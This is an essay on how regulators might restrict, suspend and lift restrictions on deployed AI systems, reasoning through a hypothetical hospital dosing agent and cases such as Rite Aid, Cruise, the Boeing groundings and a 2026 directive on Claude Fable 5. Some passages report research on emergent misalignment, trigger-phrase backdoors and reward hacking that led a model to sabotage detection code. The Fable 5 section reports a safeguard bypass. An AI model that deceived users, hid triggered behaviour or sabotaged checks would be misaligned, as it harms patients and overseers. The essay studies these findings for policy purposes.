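Several scholars reject this approach. Lynn LoPucki would ban algorithms from running businesses, expecting such businesses to be useful mainly for crime. LoPucki also suggests that they might move to the least regulated jurisdictions. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could control access to American markets and computing power. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that technology and commercial arrangements already constrain AI agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy the agents. Maarten Herbosch thinks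 that agents' dependence on constant human input weakens the case for treating them as legal persons. Arbel and colleagues consider this dated, since agents can now complete much longer tasks alone.

Even if A-corps worked as intended, they would not solve the hospital's problem. A thousand A-corps could run the same faulty weights, and suspending one would leave the others free to order medicines. The certificate would identify who should pay for an overdose, but not which other systems were likely to cause one. Patients could also be injured before market selection eliminated the badly run A-corps.

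### Models derived from a forbidden source

An authority can also identify the models it restricts by where they came from. Everalbum, a company that ran a photo app, trained a face-recognition model on users' photographs without proper consent. In May 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to destroy the photographs and to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. Destroying only the photographs would have let the company keep the model. This remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, covers copies and fine-tuned versions even if the company renames them.

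A model's origin is a good test when the wrong lies in how the company made the model, but it works less well when the wrong lies in what the model does. If a regulator banned every model derived from the ordering agent's weights, the ban would also cover a safe scheduling tool built from them. It would not cover a new model that the provider had trained from scratch with the same harmful shortcut.

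It is also hard to verify that a company has deleted a model. Perez explains that anyone with access to the weights can copy them quickly, and that further training can make a derived model difficult to recognise. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, under penalty of perjury, which an outsider could not easily check. Perez thinks that an agency with continuing supervision might develop the means to verify deletion, but that a court issuing a single order may lack the access or expertise.

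Suspension is easier to check if the authority is concerned with one use, because the hospital's records show whether the agent is still placing orders. Suspension also preserves a reference copy that an inspector could compare with a suspicious new model.

A 2024 court order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the photographs and videos it had collected for facial recognition, along with any models derived from them. The order also banned the company from using any facial recognition system in its shops or online for five years. Because the ban covers every such system, nobody has to decide whether a new system is really the old one. But it also excludes better systems, and it does not apply to other retailers that use the same software.

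Under the EU's AI Act, if the hospital put its own name on a high-risk system, it would normally become the system's legal provider, and the original company would lose that role. The original company would still have to cooperate with the hospital, but mainly to help show that the system complies with the rules. Responsibility for stopping the system could therefore move to the hospital, which is less able to stop it. Any restriction on the hospital's agent should name both the company that runs the model and the one whose name is on the product.

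Even a precisely worded restriction may not stop a company from working around it. A US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to purchases outside its app store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on those purchases, limited where the links could appear and added a warning screen. The court held Apple in contempt in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the conduct. Similarly, a provider that had to stop its agent from ordering medication for children might sell a "dosing assistant" that fills in the whole order and needs only one click from a doctor.

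### How long sanctions on companies last

Sanctions on companies usually have clearer time limits than restrictions on AI systems. A US federal court that convicts a company can put it on probation, a period of supervision under conditions such as running a compliance programme. Probation for a felony lasts one to five years, and the court can end it early after the first year. For a misdemeanour, it can last up to five years, with no minimum. Probation requires a conviction, and the five-year cap applies even if the company is still dangerous.

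The power company PG&E reached that cap. A court put it on five years' probation in January 2017, after its convictions over a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. During those years its equipment started several deadly wildfires. The probation ended in January 2022, even though the supervising judge warned that the company was still a menace to California. Other regulators still had power over the company, much as civil commitment can follow when a cap on criminal detention expires.

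Exclusion from public contracts is a closer comparison because it is meant to protect the public purchaser. Under US federal rules, agencies may exclude a company, or "debar" it, only to protect the government and not to punish the company. Debarment should generally last no more than three years. The agency can extend it if the government still needs protection, but not solely because of the facts that led to the original decision. It can also shorten the period if, for example, the company has genuinely changed its owners or managers. A temporary exclusion during an investigation normally ends after 12 months, or 18 with an extension, unless legal proceedings have begun.

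Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, public authorities can exclude a company from contracts for up to five years from a conviction for serious offences such as corruption or fraud. For most other grounds, such as grave professional misconduct, the limit is three years from the event. Both limits apply unless a final judgment has set a different period. A company can usually return earlier through "self-cleaning", which means paying or promising compensation, cooperating with investigators and taking concrete steps to prevent a repeat.

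A company can replace its managers in three years, but a model does not improve just because time passes. Self-cleaning would therefore suit the hospital's provider better than a fixed period of exclusion.

Duties can also pass to a successor. When two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the other's debts and legal duties. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that these duties can include fines for offences the absorbed company committed before the merger. In US law, a company that buys only another's assets usually does not inherit its liabilities. Exceptions include cases where the buyer agrees to take them on, merely continues the old business or helps the seller evade them. Authorities often name successors in their orders for this reason.

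A successor's duties normally last for the rest of the original order, with no separate maximum. The FTC's administrative orders usually run for 20 years, much longer than most AI products stay on sale. If the hospital's provider sold the agent's weights to another company, the buyer might get the faulty agent without the duty to keep it away from children's orders. A restriction could prevent this by requiring the provider to impose the same limits on any buyer.

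| | Human being | Company | Deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests a restriction limits | The person's, and often the family's | The company's, and those of its owners and staff | Those of the provider and users, and the system's own only if it has any |
| Whom an order binds | The person | The company, through its officers | Whoever controls a part of the system |
| What stays the same over time | One living person | A registered entity | Possibly nothing, since the weights, tools, instructions and name can all change |
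| What ends its existence | Death | Dissolution | Deletion of every copy |
| Maximum length of a restriction | A cap in some countries and none in others | Usually five years for US probation and three to five for exclusion from public contracts | Rarely any in AI laws, though a single order may set one |

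## Tying the restriction to the harmful act

After the four overdoses, the provider of the hospital's ordering agent would want to know how far a regulator may go. A rule that ties the restriction to the harmful act could make any of three claims:

- The act is a trigger, so a regulator may not restrict a system that has done no harm.
- The act limits the scope, so the restriction may not go wider than the activity that did the harm.
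- The act sets a cap, so the restriction may not be longer or harsher than the gravity of the act warrants.

A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The court in Washington, D.C., needed a criminal act before it could send Michael Jones to hospital, but the theft did not limit the length of his stay. Spain also requires an act, but it caps detention at the penalty for that act. A medical driving licence restricts only driving, even though the driver may never have hurt anyone. A cap set by reference to a harmful act can't apply without one, but a legislature could allow restrictions before any harm occurs and cap only those imposed afterwards.

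### Reasons for a link

Predictability is an argument for clear rules, whether or not they require a harmful act. If regulators can restrict a product only after it has done harm, providers and hospitals can plan around that rule. Alonso Rimo's argument for predictability concerned people's liberty, but a hospital that has moved its pharmacists to other work also needs to know when a product could be restricted. A published safety standard could be just as predictable. For example, a regulator might announce that no agent may order for children if it makes more than one tenfold error in 10,000 simulated orders.

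Requiring an act also protects providers and users against restrictions based on suspicion alone. In an invented example, a regulator tests 1,000 medical AI systems, 20 of which have a dangerous fault. The test flags 18 of the faulty systems (90%) and 49 of the sound ones (5%), so only 27% of the flagged systems are faulty.

Now suppose the regulator may restrict a flagged system only if it has also been involved in a recorded injury. In a year, 60% of the faulty systems and 1% of the sound ones are involved in one, regardless of the test result. On average, about 11 faulty systems and 0.5 sound ones meet both conditions, so about 96% of the restrictions are justified. But seven faulty systems that the test correctly identified stay in use, and the regulator can restrict the other 11 only after each has hurt someone.

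Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how bad each mistake is, as in civil commitment. The test alone would barely pass the 25% threshold suggested for the hospital's agent. If an unnecessary stop is as bad as a missed fault, the regulator should wait for better evidence. An injury would provide that evidence, but so would a second, more accurate test.

The strongest reason to limit a restriction to the harmful activity is that everyone else keeps a service that has done them no harm. In the hospital case, that service includes 180,000 adult orders a year and the discharge letters at 500 clinics.

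### The Fable 5 directive: acting before harm

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, though it had not shown that either had harmed anyone. The two share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and had given Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement that led Anthropic to withdraw both.

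The episode began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive described the finding to the Treasury secretary on 11 June. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the models off the market.

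Officials considered the finding a national security threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). One of them said that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. They also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, likewise said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to do either.

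Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique was narrow and essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. Nobody had told the company of a bypass that led to a harmful result. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

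Later tests supported Anthropic on the technical point, although the company ran them itself. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report. She thought the researchers had asked the model the sort of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

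Even if the government was right about the danger, Anthropic could not tell what it had to disprove. The Commerce Department's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. The letter identified no military use that the models made possible. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, which Anthropic says officials never raised when they discussed the bypass with the company. The hospital's provider is better placed because it can investigate four specific orders and dispute what caused them.

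The directive also had an odd scope. The bypass defeated safeguards on Fable 5, but the directive covered Mythos 5 as well, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards to users it trusted. Fear that the wrong organisations had access to Mythos 5 could justify restricting it, but that is a different danger and needs its own evidence.

The department had no statute designed for dangerous AI systems, so it had to use export law. This meant treating a foreign national's access to a model as an export, even when that person was in the United States. The Harvard essay argues that this stretches the law, since a user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, but Lawfare thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

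A regulator should still sometimes act before harm occurs. A model that could help an attacker shut down a banking system might do enormous damage the first time anyone misused it. Similarly, if a simulation had revealed one tenfold error in every 5,000 children's orders before the hospital's agent went into service, nobody should have insisted on seeing a real overdose before restricting it.

A better rule would allow restrictions based on either a harmful act or specified evidence of danger. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic began drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily people can find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on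 the first measure. The companies that would face restrictions should not make the final decision on scores, but a public agency could use the same criteria.

California ties restrictions on driverless cars less closely to harm. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can revoke a company's permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury, without waiting for one to happen. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules do not define the term. Local officials can also order driverless cars out of an emergency area, such as the streets around a fire, even if the cars have done nothing wrong. The company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Such an order seems reasonable because it is a small restriction that ends with the emergency, whereas a global withdrawal should require much stronger evidence.

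Waiting for harm also does not ensure that anyone responds to it. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 reported AI incidents and found that only 4% led a company to discontinue a product or feature. The responsible party issued some kind of statement in 51% of them. A language model classified the incidents and agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a sample, so the 4% is approximate. Still, a rule requiring an investigation after harm would probably change more than a rule forbidding action unless harm has occurred.

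### Rite Aid: how wide is the harmful activity?

The 2024 order against Rite Aid followed a long record of harm. According to the FTC, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees acting on them followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of the customers' families.

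The FTC blamed these errors largely on how Rite Aid had used the technology. The company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards. It had filled the database with low-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. One person's entry could set off alerts in dozens of shops across the country. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

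The five-year ban is somewhat broader than the harmful activity because it covers online shops as well as physical ones. But it does not restrict the rest of the pharmacy business, and the rules for related technology are more lenient. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Rite Aid may use other automated biometric surveillance if it first sets up a programme to find and address the risks to customers. It must also tell people when it enrols them in such a system and give them a way to complain. The FTC said that Rite Aid must stop using any system whose risks it cannot control.

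This arrangement would suit the hospital's agent. A regulator could ban it from handling children's orders, allow closely related tasks under supervision and leave its work on adults' orders unrestricted. The length of the ban is harder to defend. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition by 2020, but the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* records that the court did not enter the order until February 2024. The FTC's announcement does not explain why another five years would be necessary or sufficient.

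### Cruise and Tesla: one fault in many cars

The main objection to restricting only the activity that did the harm is that one harmful act may reveal a fault that every copy of the system shares. California gave this reason for stopping Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. It then began to pull over while she was still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said this second movement had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused it.

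The robotaxi was operating under Cruise's permit for commercial service, but the DMV also suspended the company's permit for testing other driverless cars because those cars might respond to a trapped pedestrian in the same way. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the company could continue testing with a safety driver behind the wheel. The suspension therefore stopped all of Cruise's cars in California that had no driver to take over. This scope matched the suspected fault, and it would have made little sense to suspend only the car involved or to ban Cruise from the street where the crash happened.

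The DMV also cited the company's conduct. It said that Cruise representatives had shown officials a video at a meeting that ended when the car first stopped, and had not mentioned the car's later movement. The department learned of that movement from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. If a regulator can't rely on a company's account, it has good reason to restrict more of the company's systems until it has better evidence. Providers therefore benefit from prompt and complete disclosure, since it allows a narrower restriction.

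In April 2026 California adopted rules that allow partial restrictions on driverless fleets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on the size of a fleet and on where, how fast and in what weather it may drive. Restricting driving conditions is useful if the danger depends on them. For example, cars that misjudge distances in heavy rain can keep driving on dry days. But Cruise's cars could have met a trapped pedestrian in any weather and on almost any street. Halving the fleet would have roughly halved the expected number of such accidents without making any remaining car safer.

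Tesla's recall of December 2023 covered even more vehicles but restricted each one much less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, had been investigating Tesla's Autopilot since 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. It suspected that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The recall was a software update with more alerts and stricter checks on the driver, and owners could keep using Autopilot.

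Recalling only the cars that had crashed would have left the same software in the others. A ban on driving Teslas would have been far too broad, because the danger arose when Autopilot was steering. But a restriction matched this closely to the fault is effective only if the diagnosis is correct and the repair works. In April 2024 the regulator opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had still crashed. It also noted that drivers could easily reverse part of the change.

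### Hornbeck: when nobody knows the cause

Authorities often have to decide on a restriction before anyone has found the fault. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The following month the US Interior Department suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. Companies that supplied the rigs with ships and services challenged the suspension in court.

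In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), federal judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on deepwater drilling that the Interior Department had imposed after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. He thought the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not explained why a failure on one rig, whose cause was not yet known, made every deepwater rig an immediate danger. Some of the engineers the department had consulted said they had never endorsed a blanket moratorium.

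An appeals court refused to put the ruling on hold while the government appealed. In July the department withdrew its order and issued another. The new order was based on the equipment a rig used instead of the depth of the water, but it affected many of the same rigs. The appeals court then dismissed the government's appeal because the original moratorium no longer existed, so it never decided whether Feldman had been right. Feldman later held the department in contempt for stopping drilling again. In 2012 the appeals court overturned the contempt ruling because his order had not clearly prohibited a new moratorium.

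*Hornbeck* is therefore weak legal authority against wide restrictions, and its reasoning is only partly convincing. If nobody knows why a rig exploded, it is hard to be confident that similar rigs are safe, but the similarity has to be relevant to the accident. The second order came closer to meeting that test because blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, were obviously connected with the disaster. Depth was a rougher guide to which rigs might fail in the same way.

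The same test applies to the hospital's agent in the first days after the overdoses. A regulator could reasonably stop children's orders at every hospital that uses the agent, because they all use the same software for the same task. The regulator should stop the discharge letters as well only if it has some reason to think that the cause of the wrong doses could also affect a letter.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

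Research on language models provides one possible reason. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a programming assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

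If training on one kind of bad behaviour can produce others, a restriction limited to the harmful activity could be far too narrow. But the researchers' comparison experiments make the finding less alarming for ordinary errors. The problem did not develop in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it in order to teach a computer security class. Bad code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, which seems to depend on training examples that imply an intention to harm or deceive the user.

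In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave harmful answers to the selected questions about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. An inspector who did not know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. The medical result is the closest to the hospital case, although the advice in the training data was deliberately bad.

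MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in training that was closer to normal practice (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, and when they later asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated.

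There is also evidence that developers can reverse the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns inside OpenAI models that were more active when the models misbehaved in this broad way. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. So even a fault that spreads widely may not require deleting the model, although the experiment with the hidden phrase is a reason to test a repaired model carefully.

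These experiments matter much more if the hospital's agent entered false weights than if it misplaced a decimal point, because a decimal error does not imply any willingness to deceive. If the agent did enter false weights, the provider should look for similar behaviour in every product that shares its training. The experiments would not justify banning all those products from the start, since they show what can happen after certain kinds of training and cannot establish what happened in this agent.

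### Letting the cause set the scope

The best way to deal with shared faults is to restrict only the systems and tasks that the cause of the harm could affect. Investigators still start with the harmful act, but the restriction may end up wider than the original activity, as with Cruise, or narrower.

In the hospital case, suppose the agent uses a separate tool to convert children's weights from pounds to kilograms, and the provider suspects this converter. It replays the year's 20,000 children's orders in a simulation with a different converter and everything else unchanged. If the original converter had nothing to do with the overdoses, the agent should again make about four tenfold errors, and the chance of seeing none would be about e⁻⁴, or 2%. Seeing none would therefore be good evidence that the original converter contributed to the overdoses, and the provider could strengthen that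 evidence by repeating the test.

If the errors continue with the new converter, the provider can keep the converter and replace the model. If the errors then disappear, that suggests the model itself misplaces decimal points when it works out small doses. The discharge letters would then need attention too, because the same model generates them. Suppose the 500 clinics produce a million letters a year, and 30,000 of them state a dose for a child. At the same error rate, about six letters a year would state ten times the right dose. The clinics have reported no harm, but a pharmacist or parent may have caught the mistakes, or nobody may have connected an injury with a letter.

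The two diagnoses lead to these restrictions:

| | Faulty unit converter | Fault in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's orders for children | Stop until the provider replaces the converter | Stop until a repaired model passes tests |
| The agent's orders for adults | Continue | Continue, with checks on the smallest doses |
| Discharge letters | Continue | Staff check the 30,000 that state a child's dose |
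| Other products that use the converter | Stop using it for children's weights | Continue |
| Other products that use the model | Continue, unless they use the converter | Stop setting children's doses until tested |

If the converter is faulty, the restriction might cover products from companies that have never bought the provider's model. If the fault is in the model, the restriction would apply to the letters, but 970,000 of them would remain unrestricted. In both cases, a rule limited to the harmful activity would fail to cover the other products. Restricting "the AI" as a whole would stop a million letters because of about six.

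Finding the cause takes time, and the provider usually controls the evidence. A regulator therefore needs a temporary restriction that covers the plausible causes, and should narrow it as tests rule them out. Immediately after the overdoses, this could mean stopping children's orders and having staff check children's doses in the letters. The provider would then have a reason to run the converter test quickly, because a clear result would end the checks on the letters.

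### Why gravity makes a poor cap

The same two diagnoses make it difficult to base a cap on how serious the harm was. The four overdoses are equally serious whichever part was faulty, but replacing a converter might take ten days, while retraining and testing a model might take a year. If the regulator treated a six-month cap as the normal length, the restriction would continue for months after the converter was replaced. With the faulty model, the same cap would end the restriction while it was still needed.

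The gravity of the harm also depends heavily on luck. A nurse may catch a tenfold dosing error before giving the medicine and miss an identical one the next day. The harm from a missed error depends on the drug, since a tenfold dose may be harmless or fatal. If the injury determined the maximum length of a restriction, two hospitals with the same fault could face restrictions of very different lengths. A more dangerous agent might face a shorter restriction than a safer one because a nurse had so far caught its errors.

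Defenders of a cap can reply that luck also affects criminal penalties, and that Spain still uses those penalties to protect people who are not to blame. An AI system without interests does not need that protection. Its users have a claim to a working service, but they gain nothing if an agent returns while it still gives children the wrong dose.

The gravity of the harm is better used to decide how harsh a restriction may be. A regulator should not delete a model because it occasionally misspells a patient's name, even if deletion is the only certain way to stop the mistakes. The regulator should consider what harm the fault could plausibly cause in future and how probable that harm is. Past injuries are only part of the evidence for this. A fault might therefore justify stopping children's orders immediately even if it has injured nobody, and a single freak accident might justify no more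 than a warning to staff.

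## Setting a time limit

A regulator cannot use the seriousness of the four overdoses to decide when the hospital's agent should be allowed to order medication for children again. There may be other reasons to set a date, and they depend on what is supposed to happen then.

### Four forms of time limit

A fixed term runs for a period that the authority chooses at the start. The US moratorium on deepwater drilling had a term of six months, and Rite Aid's ban on facial recognition has one of five years. In July 2013 a parked oil train rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and killed 47 people. As Perez recounts, Canada's transport department then ordered railways not to leave a locomotive unattended on main track if it was coupled to tank cars loaded with dangerous goods. The order ran until 11:59 p.m. on 31 December.

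A cap sets only the maximum length of a restriction, like Spain's limit on detaining people acquitted because of mental disorder. If a provider repairs its product early, the authority can lift the restriction at once under a cap, whereas a strict fixed term would keep it in place until the term ends.

A sunset also has a date, but the authority can renew it with reasons, while conditional lifting has no date at all.

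The forms differ most when everybody does nothing:

| Form | Can it end early? | Can it continue past the date? | If nobody acts | A real order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Not normally | No | It ends | The six-month drilling moratorium |
| Cap | Yes | No | It ends at the maximum | Detention under Spain's Criminal Code |
| Sunset | Yes | Yes, with reasons | It ends | A 60-day order under the US Clean Air Act |
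| Conditional lifting | Yes, on proof | There is no date | It continues | The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX |

### Two grounded aircraft

In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, and the European regulator did so the next day. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), followed on 13 March. Perez notes that the FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before any finding about the cause.

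The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that investigators and regulators then identified seven safety issues that had played a part in the crashes. The best known concerned an automatic flight control system that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing submitted new software that relied on two flight control computers at once.

Checking the repair took much longer than identifying the problem. In 2019 the FAA began testing how the software handled failures, and it finished in August 2020. Crews from four airlines took part in tests of pilots' workload, auditors checked that the code met the safety requirements, and the FAA and Boeing flew the modified plane. A panel of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the changes, and the FAA dealt with all of the panel's recommendations on returning the plane to service. The head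 of the FAA took the new pilot training and flew the plane for two hours.

The FAA lifted the 737 MAX grounding order on 18 November 2020, but the existing US fleet needed repairs before flying again, and airlines also had to train their pilots, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). The FAA individually inspected each plane built during the grounding. Levin (2020) reported that the 20-month grounding was the longest of any jetliner in US history.

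The Boeing 787 returned to service much sooner. In January 2013 lithium-ion batteries failed on two of the planes, one of them parked in Boston with no passengers aboard. On 16 January the FAA prohibited further flight until the operator modified the battery system by an approved method (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, Federal Register, 2013). No such method existed yet, and investigators did not know why the batteries had failed.

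Boeing and the FAA considered every cause they could think of and designed a repair to cover them all. The FAA (2013) describes three layers of protection. Changes to the battery and its charger made the cells less likely to fail. Insulation between the cells made it harder for a failure to spread. If the battery still failed, a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside kept heat and smoke away from the rest of the plane. The parts and labour cost about $465,000 per plane.

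The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the planes began flying again after three months, while investigators were still looking for the cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its conclusion only in December 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014). The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell and to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of such a fault. If the FAA had waited for that finding, the grounding would have lasted more than 22 months.

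A restriction should therefore be lifted once the danger is under control, even if nobody has explained it yet. At the hospital, the equivalent of the steel enclosure would be a limit in the pharmacy software that rejects any dose too large for a child of that age. It would catch a misplaced decimal point whether the converter or the model caused it. A false weight would not bypass the limit, which is based on age, but an agent that had already falsified one field might also falsify the age.

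Conditional lifting worked for these planes partly because Boeing badly wanted them back in the air. Its shares had lost half their value by the time the 737 MAX returned, according to Levin. The provider of the hospital's agent has much less at stake. If the provider judged a repair not worth the money, the restriction would become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

### A 60-day limit on emergency orders

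The US Clean Air Act puts the pressure on the authority instead. Under its emergency powers section, the Environmental Protection Agency can ask a court to stop pollution that presents an imminent and substantial danger. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can issue its own order, which takes effect immediately. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate.

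The order lapses after 60 days unless the agency has sued by then. A lawsuit keeps it in force for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees. This is stricter than an ordinary sunset clause because the agency can't renew its own order indefinitely.

The EPA used this power in May 2021 against Limetree Bay, an oil refinery on the Caribbean island of St Croix, after four incidents there. Residents reported that some of the releases had made them ill. The company had announced a voluntary shutdown the day before the order (Justice Department, 2021). The order made the shutdown mandatory and required safety audits and a plan to correct the problems. It could end early if the EPA decided that the refinery was fit to resume, so it combined a sunset with conditional lifting. In July the government sued to keep the restriction in place, and filing the complaint automatically added 14 days (Justice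 Department, 2021).

Choosing the length of a sunset is hard. Until 1990 these orders lasted only 24 hours without a lawsuit, and 48 hours after one unless a court extended them. Such a short limit protects a company from a careless agency, but it gives the agency hardly any time to find out what went wrong. Sixty days would be enough to test the hospital's unit converter, but probably not to retrain the model.

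Under the aircraft orders, Boeing had to act before its planes could fly again, whereas under the refinery order, the EPA had to act to keep the refinery shut. If the EPA had done nothing, the refinery could legally have restarted, even without repairs.

### Stopping and restarting AI systems

Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT worked much like a restriction that is lifted once conditions are met. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, such as clearer information about how OpenAI used people's data. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April after making several of them. The authority had set a deadline for the changes, which is different from setting a date for the block to end whether or not OpenAI made them.

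The June 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also lifted on the basis of evidence, but Anthropic had to negotiate their removal with officials who had published neither their order nor their evidence. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest and that the request relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI had released the model by 9 July. Neither episode established a rule about how long a future restriction or delay may last.

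Calls for broader pauses have followed. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to slow the development of automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checks on new capabilities. Perez objects that such proposals concern the pace of development and do not settle when a system already in use should stop or on what conditions it may restart. A company that promises to resume "when safeguards are in place" has chosen conditional lifting. For that promise to be useful, the company must describe the safeguards clearly and outsiders must be able to check them.

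### Whether waiting makes a model safer

A model with fixed weights is as dangerous on the last day of a restriction as on the first, whereas people change while they are detained, because they grow older, recover from an illness or learn to manage it. If the hospital switches the agent off for six months, it avoids about two tenfold errors, but the agent will still make four a year once it is switched back on.

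There is a serious objection to fixed terms and caps. A person may change during a five-year restriction, but a model that has not been repaired will resume making the same errors when the restriction ends.

But the hospital uses a deployed system in which the weights are only one part, and most of the rest can change. For example, the pharmacy software can gain a dose limit, or the provider can replace the converter. Such changes may have a large effect. In OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident, giving the research model ChatGPT's instructions and software could make it more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure.

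A system with fixed weights can also become more or less dangerous as the people and software around it change. Pharmacists who know about the four overdoses will check small children's doses more carefully, but a year later some of them will have left and the others may have gone back to trusting the agent. An update to the pharmacy software could introduce a new conversion error. People who want to misuse a public chatbot can share methods for getting around its safeguards.

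The case for a restriction changes as the regulator learns more about the fault, even if the system stays the same. In the first week, the regulator can't tell whether the converter or the model caused the wrong doses. A month of testing may settle it, and the regulator might then find that the agent was never responsible. The danger a person poses and the evidence about it tend to change together. With software, the evidence can change while the danger stays the same, so the agent may be harmless for months before anyone can show it.

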